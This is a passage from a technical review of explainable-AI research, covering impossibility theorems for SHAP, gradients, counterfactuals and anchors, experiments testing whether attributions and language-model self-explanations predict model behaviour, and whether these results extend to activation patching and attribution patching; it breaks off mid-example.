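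The new tree gives her the same prediction and the same SHAP values as the old one, and it fits all $n$ coin tosses. This works for any labels and any number of applicants, so $F_{\text{explain}}$ has a complexity of 1, the same as $F_{\text{predict}}$. Explaining more applicants doesn't help, since each explanation only adds another cross.

Günther and colleagues state this for every tree, but step 4 does not work for all of them. If the model outputs 1 for everyone, the average output is already at its maximum, and any change lowers it. You can then identify the model from the SHAP values, because they sum to zero, which means the average output is also 1.

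The argument also fails if the user knows that the tree has a depth of at most $K$. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ leaves, and some labellings use them all, leaving none to restore the average. SHAP is therefore informative for shallow trees if $n$ is large enough.

The negative result also holds for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution there. This is because the contribution of this applicant's income does not limit what a different income level would contribute.

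"Uninformative" is a strong word for these results. By completeness, subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction gives the model's average output over the population, which is a distribution claim. Similarly, an anchor with 95% precision correctly describes 95% of the people who satisfy its rule, yet Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. This is because Rademacher complexity lets us choose the model after drawing the inputs, and for any particular group of people, some tree with the right precision treats them all differently. The negative results therefore show that neighbourhood and universal claims don't follow from the explanation, but they don't rule out distribution claims.

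### What the user has to know

Günther and colleagues pair each negative result with conditions that reverse it.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | the slopes, and how fast they change, have known limits |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
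| Counterfactual | any continuous or differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the slopes have a known limit and the user also sees the output at the counterfactual |

A limit on how fast the slope changes lets the gradient support a neighbourhood claim. Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit. If the feature goes up by 0.4, the output rises by 0.4, give or take $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the rise is between 0.24 and 0.56. A limit on the slope alone would not be enough, because the output could start falling just past the input.

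Knowing that the model is nearly linear is not enough either. The function $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ never differs from $t$ by more than 0.01, but its slope is 11 at $t = 0$ and −9 at about $t = 0.003$. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable models known only to lie within some small distance of a linear function.

A guarantee about one region can make an explanation informative even if we don't know that the model is simple everywhere. An anchor with 100% precision is informative for any model, since everyone in the region gets the same decision (apart from a set of probability zero). A counterfactual is also informative for any model if the provider guarantees that no closer input changes the decision. In practice, counterfactual algorithms search for a nearby input with a different decision and stop when they find one, so their results don't come with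 this guarantee. The gradient is informative for all models with limited slopes if it comes with a radius within which it changes only slowly.

A weakness of these positive results is that any reduction in complexity counts, however small. A limit on how fast slopes change could be so loose that the gradient supports claims only about differences too small to matter. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation must carry to be useful.

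They also consider the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, so it is unfair to expect information about others. They reply that the algorithms themselves use the model's behaviour at other inputs, and that judging an algorithm would be very hard if we treated each of its explanations in isolation. The objection still holds for claims about a single input, since these make no prediction about other applicants.

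### Advice that has to jump

So far the difficulty has been that the user doesn't know the model. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves an impossibility result that holds even if the attribution method has complete knowledge of the model. The result concerns neighbourhood claims, because the paper assumes that a user can change her features by at most some distance $\delta$.

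They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough improvement is within reach, the attributions point in the direction of one. If there are several such directions, any of them will do, and the length of the attribution vector doesn't matter. They call the method robust if a small change in the input never causes a jump in the attributions, so that similar people get similar advice. They prove (Theorem 3) that for some continuous models, no attribution method can have both properties.

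Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x^2$, and users want to raise the output by 0.5 but can change $x$ by at most 1. Moving right by 1 changes the output by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. Moving left by 1 changes it by $-2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \le 0.25$. Users below −0.25 can succeed only by moving left, so they need a negative attribution, and users above 0.25 need a positive one. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere in between. A user at that point could reach the improvement by moving in either direction, but an attribution of zero doesn't give them a direction.

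Integrated Gradients fails on a similar example of theirs, $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, when users want to lower the output. With the baseline at 0, the attribution is negative on both sides of the peak, but users on the right have to increase $x$ and users on the left have to decrease it. Telling users to move against the attribution instead would work only for those on the right.

Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse where it exists, so they cannot also be robust. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the advice for a person near the centre is to move to the closest point on the edge, and a tiny step across the centre reverses that advice. At the centre itself, all points on the edge are equally close. Such exact ties are rare, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that many people may be close to one.

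The theorem proves only that such models exist, so a particular bank's model may not be one of them. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, because it arises wherever people in one region have to move one way and people in a partly overlapping region have to move the other way. It disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest accepted input is then unique and shifts gradually as the person's features change. Linear models satisfy this condition, but few complex ones do. A provider can also avoid the conflict by listing several directions that would work instead of one. If a provider has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues think recourse matters more than robustness. That seems right, because consistent advice doesn't help an applicant if it doesn't work.

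### Accurate in one neighbourhood

The size of the neighbourhood matters too. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient, each approximate the model with the linear function $g$ that fits it best over some random set of alternative inputs. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in which alternatives they use. The gradient uses alternatives extremely close to the input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero uses points on the line from zero to the input, and SHAP uses versions of the input with some features switched off.

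Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple approximation. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d$ in another.

For example, let the model be $x^2$ for inputs between −1 and 1. The tangent at 0.5 is the line $x - 0.25$, and its error is $(x - 0.5)^2$. Within 0.1 of 0.5 the error is at most 0.01, but at $x = -1$ it is 2.25. The best line for the whole range is the constant 0.5, whose largest error is 0.5, so $d = 0.5$.

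This theorem is much weaker than Bilodeau and colleagues'. It follows almost directly from the definition of $d$. If no line fits the model everywhere with an error below $d$, any given line must miss by at least $d$ somewhere, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes that point. That neighbourhood may be far wider than the one the user cares about. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out accurate claims about a neighbourhood, but it shows that an explanation has to specify its neighbourhood, and that being accurate there doesn't make it accurate everywhere. But if the model belongs to the class of simple functions used to explain it, then $d = 0$, and a method that passes Han and colleagues' test for choosing among methods can recover the whole model from one neighbourhood.

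Their framework also suggests measuring the explanation's error on fresh inputs from the stated neighbourhood, a check that anyone who can run the model could do. LIME, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, could easily include this step. Han and colleagues know of no implementation that does, and warn that LIME may therefore fit the few copies it has tried but fit the rest of the neighbourhood poorly.

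### Checking explanations from outside

People affected by a model usually can't run it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether these people could still catch a company that invents its explanations if they pooled the decisions and explanations each of them received.

In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. An explanation is bad if its classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate the share of bad explanations, which is a distribution claim about how often neighbourhood claims are true.

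To test an explanation, the auditor needs data on other people who fall inside its region. How much data depends on the *locality* $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor with enough data can succeed, and that the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so if the smallest region contains a tenth as many people, the audit needs about ten times as much data.

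They then show how small the regions may have to be, using an example where the data lie on three nested spheres of almost equal radius in $d$ dimensions. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Suppose an explanation covers a ball around a point on the outer sphere and separates the classes with a flat boundary. Either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of its region, or the region contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

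The auditor's difficulty comes from having to wait for people to turn up in the region by chance. An auditor who could run the model on chosen inputs could choose them all from that region, although she would still need to know which inputs are realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that verification requires more access to the model. Their bounds don't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't specify a region to test it in. This isn't an advantage of SHAP, because it leaves the auditor with no definite claim to check.

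### Correlated features and complete faithfulness

Attributions can also be wrong when users apply them to other models trained for the same task. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 theorem, concerns features so closely correlated that training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. For instance, if salary and total income rise and fall together, one model may rely on salary and another on total income while making nearly the same predictions.

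*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with each model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same across the models, and complete if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up. If two models rank salary and total income in opposite orders, any ranking that orders the pair the same way for both must disagree with one of them. Averaging the attributions over all the models gives a stable result, but the two features tie, so the average doesn't show which one a given model uses. The theorem doesn't affect a claim about one fixed model on a single input, but it matters if a bank retrains its model and assumes that last year's explanations still apply.

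Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. They instead divide the inputs into regions where the same features matter to a similar degree, and measure importance within each region.

Suzuki (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, considers universal claims. He proves that if a system performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful to its behaviour. He recommends explaining only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application.

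### Simplicity as part of the evidence

If the model is smooth enough, even a complete attribution can support a claim about the model's behaviour near the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth models, complete, linear methods that meet some further conditions give nearly the same result as multiplying each feature by the model's slope in that feature at the input. For linear models the match is exact.

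We can see why in the one-feature example of models A and B. The input is 0, the baseline is −1, and the attribution is 1, which is the average slope between them. If the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, the slope at the input can differ from this average by at most 0.5, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. By the same reasoning, the output rises throughout the interval from −0.4 to 0.4. Model B falls there, but the limit on slope changes excludes it because its slope jumps from 3 to −1 at a single point. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply.

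Real models may not be this smooth. ReLU networks can bend sharply, but Günther and colleagues cite research showing that image classifiers can be accurate with low curvature. The user would have to learn the limit from someone who has examined the model.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the provider responsible for this. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual explanation is that she should save 100 Deutschmarks. On the card, the provider adds that any larger amount would also work, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and that her housing and other loans make no difference. The provider also warns that a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision. With a more irregular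 model, such as a random forest, saving more than the suggested amount could get her rejected again.

The card turns a fact about one other input into a claim about a whole region, which the provider can make only after examining the model across that region. The same holds for the limits on tree depth, curvature and the shape of the accepted set. An explanation of one prediction narrows down what the model might do elsewhere only when combined with knowledge of how simple or smooth the model is. That knowledge has to come from the model's weights, how it was built or running it on other inputs.

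## Experiments that check attributions against what the model does

The theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead people about networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers test this by changing an input and comparing the model's output with what someone predicted from the explanation.

### Ten networks for each dataset

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections. The tables cover wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone. The image collections are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). For each dataset, they trained ten networks of similar accuracy from different random starts and drew 20 inputs from the test set.

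They found the right answers by running the networks. For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input, changing only that feature, and gave it evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side of the original value. In the recourse task, the output counts as rising if its average is higher over the half of the copies with higher feature values than over the other half. In the spurious-feature task, a feature counts as mattering if changing it makes the output vary more than in 80% of a comparison sample.

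The researchers used a simple rule in place of the user. It output "rises" in the recourse task whenever the attribution was above a threshold, and "matters" in the other task whenever the attribution's absolute value was above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the results as *ROC curves*.

Suppose the output rises in 100 cases and falls in another 100. At some threshold, the rule predicts a rise in 80 of the rising cases and 30 of the falling ones. Its true positive rate (the sensitivity) is 0.8 and its false positive rate (one minus the specificity) is 0.3, which gives a point on the curve 0.3 across and 0.8 up. Lowering the threshold adds both correct and incorrect predictions of a rise, moving the point up and to the right. If the rule predicted a rise in 60 cases of each kind, the point would lie on the diagonal, where randomly guessing "rises" 60% of the time would also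 put it on average. A good attribution method gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner.

These rates are averages over features and inputs, whereas the theorem is about the worst case over models. A curve along the diagonal therefore shows that the attributions are about as good as guessing on average for ordinary trained networks, which the theorem doesn't imply.

The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, an all-zero baseline generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum, but both were often near chance. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which are all local methods, did much better than chance on some tabular tasks but failed on others. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was near chance. Neighbourhoods from 1% to 50% of a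 feature's range gave similar results.

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. That would fit Günther and colleagues' theorems, where the gradient becomes informative once slopes and curvature are limited.

The image results are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, and the experiment tested only a sample of ten, whereas someone worried about a watermark wants to know about many pixels together. Changing one pixel slightly may hardly affect the output. In neighbourhoods narrower than 1%, the computed output didn't change, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Some of the image answers treated as correct may therefore have depended on tiny differences. Even the gradient failed on images, and the theorem doesn't cover the gradient, so completeness and linearity can't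 explain its failure.

Another limit of the design is that all ten networks for a dataset share the same 20 inputs, so the spread of the curves shows how much the result varies across networks but not across inputs. The networks were also small by current standards. Finally, a threshold rule doesn't use the background knowledge that a person brings to an attribution, such as a loan officer's knowledge that higher income usually helps.

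### People who predict the output

Earlier experiments used human readers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tried to isolate how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's outputs, using two tests. In *forward simulation*, participants study some examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs of the same kind. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of that input. The second test is closer to the neighbourhood claims that the theorem is about.

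Participants made each set of predictions twice, first without explanations and then with them. The researchers balanced the examples so that nobody could do well by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, the altered input had a 50% chance of getting the same prediction as the original. The two models were neural networks, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned over $50,000.

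The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME
- anchors
- a path of small edits that leads to a different prediction (Decision Boundary)
- a similar known example (Prototype)
- a combination of the other four (Composite)

Before seeing explanations, participants were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. Hase and Bansal report twenty comparisons of how explanations changed accuracy, grouping the same responses once by dataset and once by type of test. Only two showed a clear effect. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.83), and the Prototype method raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points (±8.55). At the 5% level, we would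 expect about one in twenty comparisons to show an effect by chance, so both results need replication. The intervals are also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

One of the reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Its prediction changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule didn't apply to the altered version. LIME gave the three changed words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them wouldn't matter. Only 7 of the 13 responses people gave after reading the explanations were correct.

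Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's behaviour better with explanations they rated highly. Asking users whether an explanation makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict.

This study doesn't test the theorem directly, because it included neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients. It also had no group that made both rounds of predictions without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains. The Prototype method explains a network built around prototypes, so its success doesn't carry over to explanations of an arbitrary model.

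### Spurious features that nobody suspects

In these tests the participants knew which change they had to predict. A safety check is harder, because the developer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created this situation by training image classifiers on altered data. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background.

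They confirmed that a model relied on the signal by adding it to images the model had put in other classes. They classed a model as spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images into the class associated with the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. This tests a distribution claim by running the model.

The researchers then scored how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the signal, where 1 means identical. For Integrated Gradients on tagged X-rays of hands, the score was 0.67 for spurious models and 0.46 for normal ones. In a dog-breed task, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. For the gradient in the same task, they were 0.71 and 0.76, so the map highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a normal model relied on it.

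Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who saw only a spurious model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad maps lowered the median to 3, still short of rejection, whether or not the researchers had told participants to expect spurious signals. Only TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, lowered the median to 2, and only among participants who knew about possible spurious signals.

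The study shows that these explanations didn't lead people to reject a faulty model. It leaves open whether the attributions contain the necessary information in a form that people can't read. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that attributions often do contain it. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

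With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes, depending on the signal, and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second collection, it did nearly as well when the image came from an unrelated class and didn't contain the signal, although people couldn't see anything unusual in those maps.

This is the strongest evidence here that complete attributions can carry information about a trained model's behaviour on other inputs. It doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the classifier had extra information from 140 models produced by the same training procedure, each labelled by whether it relied on the signal. Building such a detector requires knowing the signal well enough to train models on it, so the signal is unknown only in the sense that the classifier isn't given a description of it. Cardozo and colleagues didn't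 test whether a detector trained on one signal would recognise a different one.

### Where attributions succeed

The experiments suggest that attributions do best on tabular data, where models may be close to linear. But even when attributions reveal a linear model's slopes exactly, users can go wrong by treating them as facts about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews work on *suppressor variables*, features that have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts but still help it make the prediction. For example, suppose the first feature is a signal plus noise, and the second is the noise alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all give $x_2$ importance, although it is unrelated to the signal. These attributions describe the model correctly, because its output falls when $x_2$ rises, but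 a doctor would be wrong to conclude from them that $x_2$ is a sign of disease.

Some uses of attributions require only a claim about one input. Suppose a clerk enters an applicant's income as 3,000 dollars instead of 30,000, and the model predicts a risk far above average for the applicant. A large SHAP value for income would give the bank a reason to check that entry. The bank could then correct it and run the model again, without using the attribution to infer anything about other incomes.

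Adebayo and colleagues recommend a similar use for attributions. A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a visible tag can take images containing the tag and compute attributions for the class it would indicate. Because the researchers also found false alarms, she should use the attributions only to decide what to test, then get her evidence by removing the tag and seeing whether the model's prediction changes.

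### Language models that explain themselves

Since 2025, much of the work on predicting outputs from explanations has concerned language models, which can explain their answers in words. These *self-explanations* aren't feature attributions, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but we can test them in the same way. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not starfish can swim.

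Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. These predictors saw the original question and answer, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

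The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79% with the explanation, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

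A plausible explanation might help predict a model's behaviour even if it revealed nothing specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. A model's own explanations therefore seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of the gain doesn't require the explanation to report what happened inside the model that gave the answer.

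The average also obscures serious failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. NSG varied from 6% on such moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

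Some of these errors arise because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this instead of relying on single runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by repeatedly asking two models the same questions. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of about 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore explains less than half of that model's shortfall from 100%.

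*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as judges, with 50 questions and seven altered versions of each. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too, though the altered questions covered a single domain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same kind of test to both feature attributions put into words and explanations that models write themselves.

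A more recent paper, *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), found no such benefit. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five other language models, which ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The paper suggests that the tasks may explain the difference from Mayne and colleagues' result. That is plausible, because a table of patient data lists the few features that could matter and an explanation only has to pick out the right ones, whereas far more could change in an open-ended transcript. For now, there is good evidence that self-explanations help on average with structured yes-or-no questions, but not that they help in general.

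Researchers are also trying to train models to give explanations that better predict their behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, however, the trained models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong.

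## Whether the theorem covers interventions inside the network

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend finding out how a model responds to a changed input by running it on that input, instead of relying on complete and linear attributions. Activation patching changes an activation instead of the input, but it also runs the model, so their theorem may seem to have no bearing on it.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss interventions on activations, and no published paper appears to extend their theorem to patching or circuits. The arguments below apply the theorem's definitions and proof to cases the original paper doesn't address, and they are new except where a source is cited.

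### Patching and the theorem's premises

Suppose an experimenter patches components that sit side by side in one layer. Write $h = (h_1, \dots, h_p)$ for their activations on the clean prompt and $h'$ for their activations on the second prompt. Let $M(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes from them, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of patching component $j$ is the drop in this score:

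$$\Delta_j = M(h) - M(h_1, \dots, h'_j, \dots, h_p)$$

In the theorem's terms, the activations are the features, the second prompt supplies the baseline, and the rest of the network is the model.

Patching is not complete. Suppose the rest of the network computes $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ and both activations are 1, so the output is 1. Setting either activation to zero alone changes nothing, because the other is still 1, but setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The two separate effects sum to 0, whereas the numbers from a complete method would sum to 1. Patching in the opposite direction also fails to give 1. If both activations start at zero, restoring either one alone brings the output back to 1, so the effects sum to 2.

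Real networks can behave like this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that algorithms for finding circuits handle backup behaviour poorly, where one component takes over when another fails. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that interventions tend to reveal outputs with several sufficient causes. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption it lists is that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and this assumption rules out such behaviour.

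However, patching is linear. If $M$ is a sum of functions that each depend on one activation, $m_1(h_1) + \dots + m_p(h_p)$, then patching $h_j$ changes only $m_j$, by the same amount as if $m_j$ were the whole model. The theorem's two assumptions usually hold as well. Experimenters choose a second prompt on which the important activations differ, so the baseline lies outside a small neighbourhood of the clean value. And unless the component is near the output, the rest of the network contains enough MLPs and attention heads to represent many nonlinear functions of its activation.

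The theorem as stated doesn't cover patching, because patching isn't complete. For max, the patching effects don't add up to the total change, because the two activations interact. But the proof needs completeness only for sums of one-feature functions, and for these the effects do add up.

Suppose the feature in the proof is now a component's activation, with value 0 on the clean prompt and −1 on the second prompt, and models A and B are two possible versions of the rest of the network. Patching lowers the output from 0 to −1 in both versions, an effect of 1. Yet raising the activation slightly from 0 raises A's output and lowers B's. Patching other components as well doesn't help tell A from B, because every patched run between these two prompts sets this activation to either 0 or −1.

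A patching effect is no better than an attribution as evidence about how small changes to an activation affect behaviour. For example, if a researcher has only a published list of patching effects, the proof applies when she uses it to infer whether making a component 10% stronger would strengthen the behaviour.

The experimenter is usually in a better position, partly because patching normally answers a different question, namely what the output would be if the activation took its value from the Colosseum prompt. The patched run measures that output directly, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer it. The baseline is among the values that the question is about, so the theorem's Assumption 1 fails.

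The experimenter can also run the network again. Setting the activation to 0.4 gives 0.4 in A and −0.4 in B, so one run is enough to distinguish them. If she also knows a limit on how steeply $M$ can change, the guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for repeated queries applies here too, with the activation in place of the input feature. The theorem does not cover patching because the experimenter can choose which values to try, but she loses that advantage if she keeps only one score per component.

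### Attribution patching

Experimenters often can't afford to patch everything. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and testing each one takes a separate run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients:

$$\hat\Delta_j = \nabla_{h_j} M(h) \cdot (h_j - h'_j)$$

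This first-order estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial slope all the way to the patched value. For the product $ab$ at $(2,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, it gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $a$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $b$. Real patching also gives 6 and 6, since the output is linear in each factor separately. The numbers sum to 12, twice the output, so attribution patching isn't complete either and, like the gradient, falls outside the theorem.

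Attribution patching's estimate fails when the gradient changes between the feature's original value and its replacement. In Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature network, the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates that setting the feature to 0 would have no effect, although it would reduce the output to 0.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's estimation errors on 14 pairs of models and tasks, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they averaged the size of the errors for the five components with the largest real patching effects, then divided by the range of the real effects. The result varied from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual recall.

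Errors of this size can lead a researcher to leave a component out of a circuit. When GPT-2 small has to supply the next name, one head that detects repeated names has the 7th-largest effect under real patching. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would miss it. Across all heads, the two rankings agree moderately, with a Kendall correlation between 0.35 and 0.72, where 1 means the same order.

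Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. If $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the size of the error is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\delta^{\top} H \delta|$$

Earlier corrections used only the curvature of the component's own activation function. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding a term for this downstream curvature takes one more backward pass. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the added term cut the error from 18.1% to 12.0%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 3.0%. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error only to 64.4%.

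Dividing the same term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score, where a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In tests on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

So attribution patching, unlike a real patching effect, reliably shows how the score responds to small enough changes in the activation in the direction of the patch. Dividing the estimate by the known change in the activation gives the slope in that direction, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient works for this kind of question. But researchers mostly use attribution patching to predict the effect of a full replacement, for which it has no such guarantee.

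Another variant, *RelP* (2025), replaces the gradient with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. On the name task, it agreed with real patching more closely than attribution patching did. The rules determine whether its scores are complete, so whether the theorem applies to RelP is undecided.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

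Integrated Gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the slope between baseline and input. Hanna and colleagues apply this idea inside the network in a method they call *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It blends the embeddings of the two prompts, which are the lists of numbers that represent the words as they enter the network. Let $e$ be the embeddings of the clean prompt and $e'$ those of the corrupted one. For the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

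$$(h_u - h'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Hanna and colleagues use five blends.

They compared EAP-IG with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the real effects on every task, and attribution patching's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the real effects, and attribution patching ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG did better on the top few dozen connections, which matter most for a circuit.

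The circuits differed more than these correlations would suggest. On subject-verb agreement, circuits built from attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the name task, circuits from real patching recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while circuits from either approximation levelled off at about 60%. In a later benchmark that Makou and colleagues cite, a version of EAP-IG had the best average result. However, finding good circuits does not show that a method estimates single effects accurately.

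A small example shows how the average can be wrong. Let the embedding be a single number $x$ that goes from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. It produces the activation $h = x^2$, and the score is $M = h^2$. Patching $h$ to its corrupted value lowers the score by 1.

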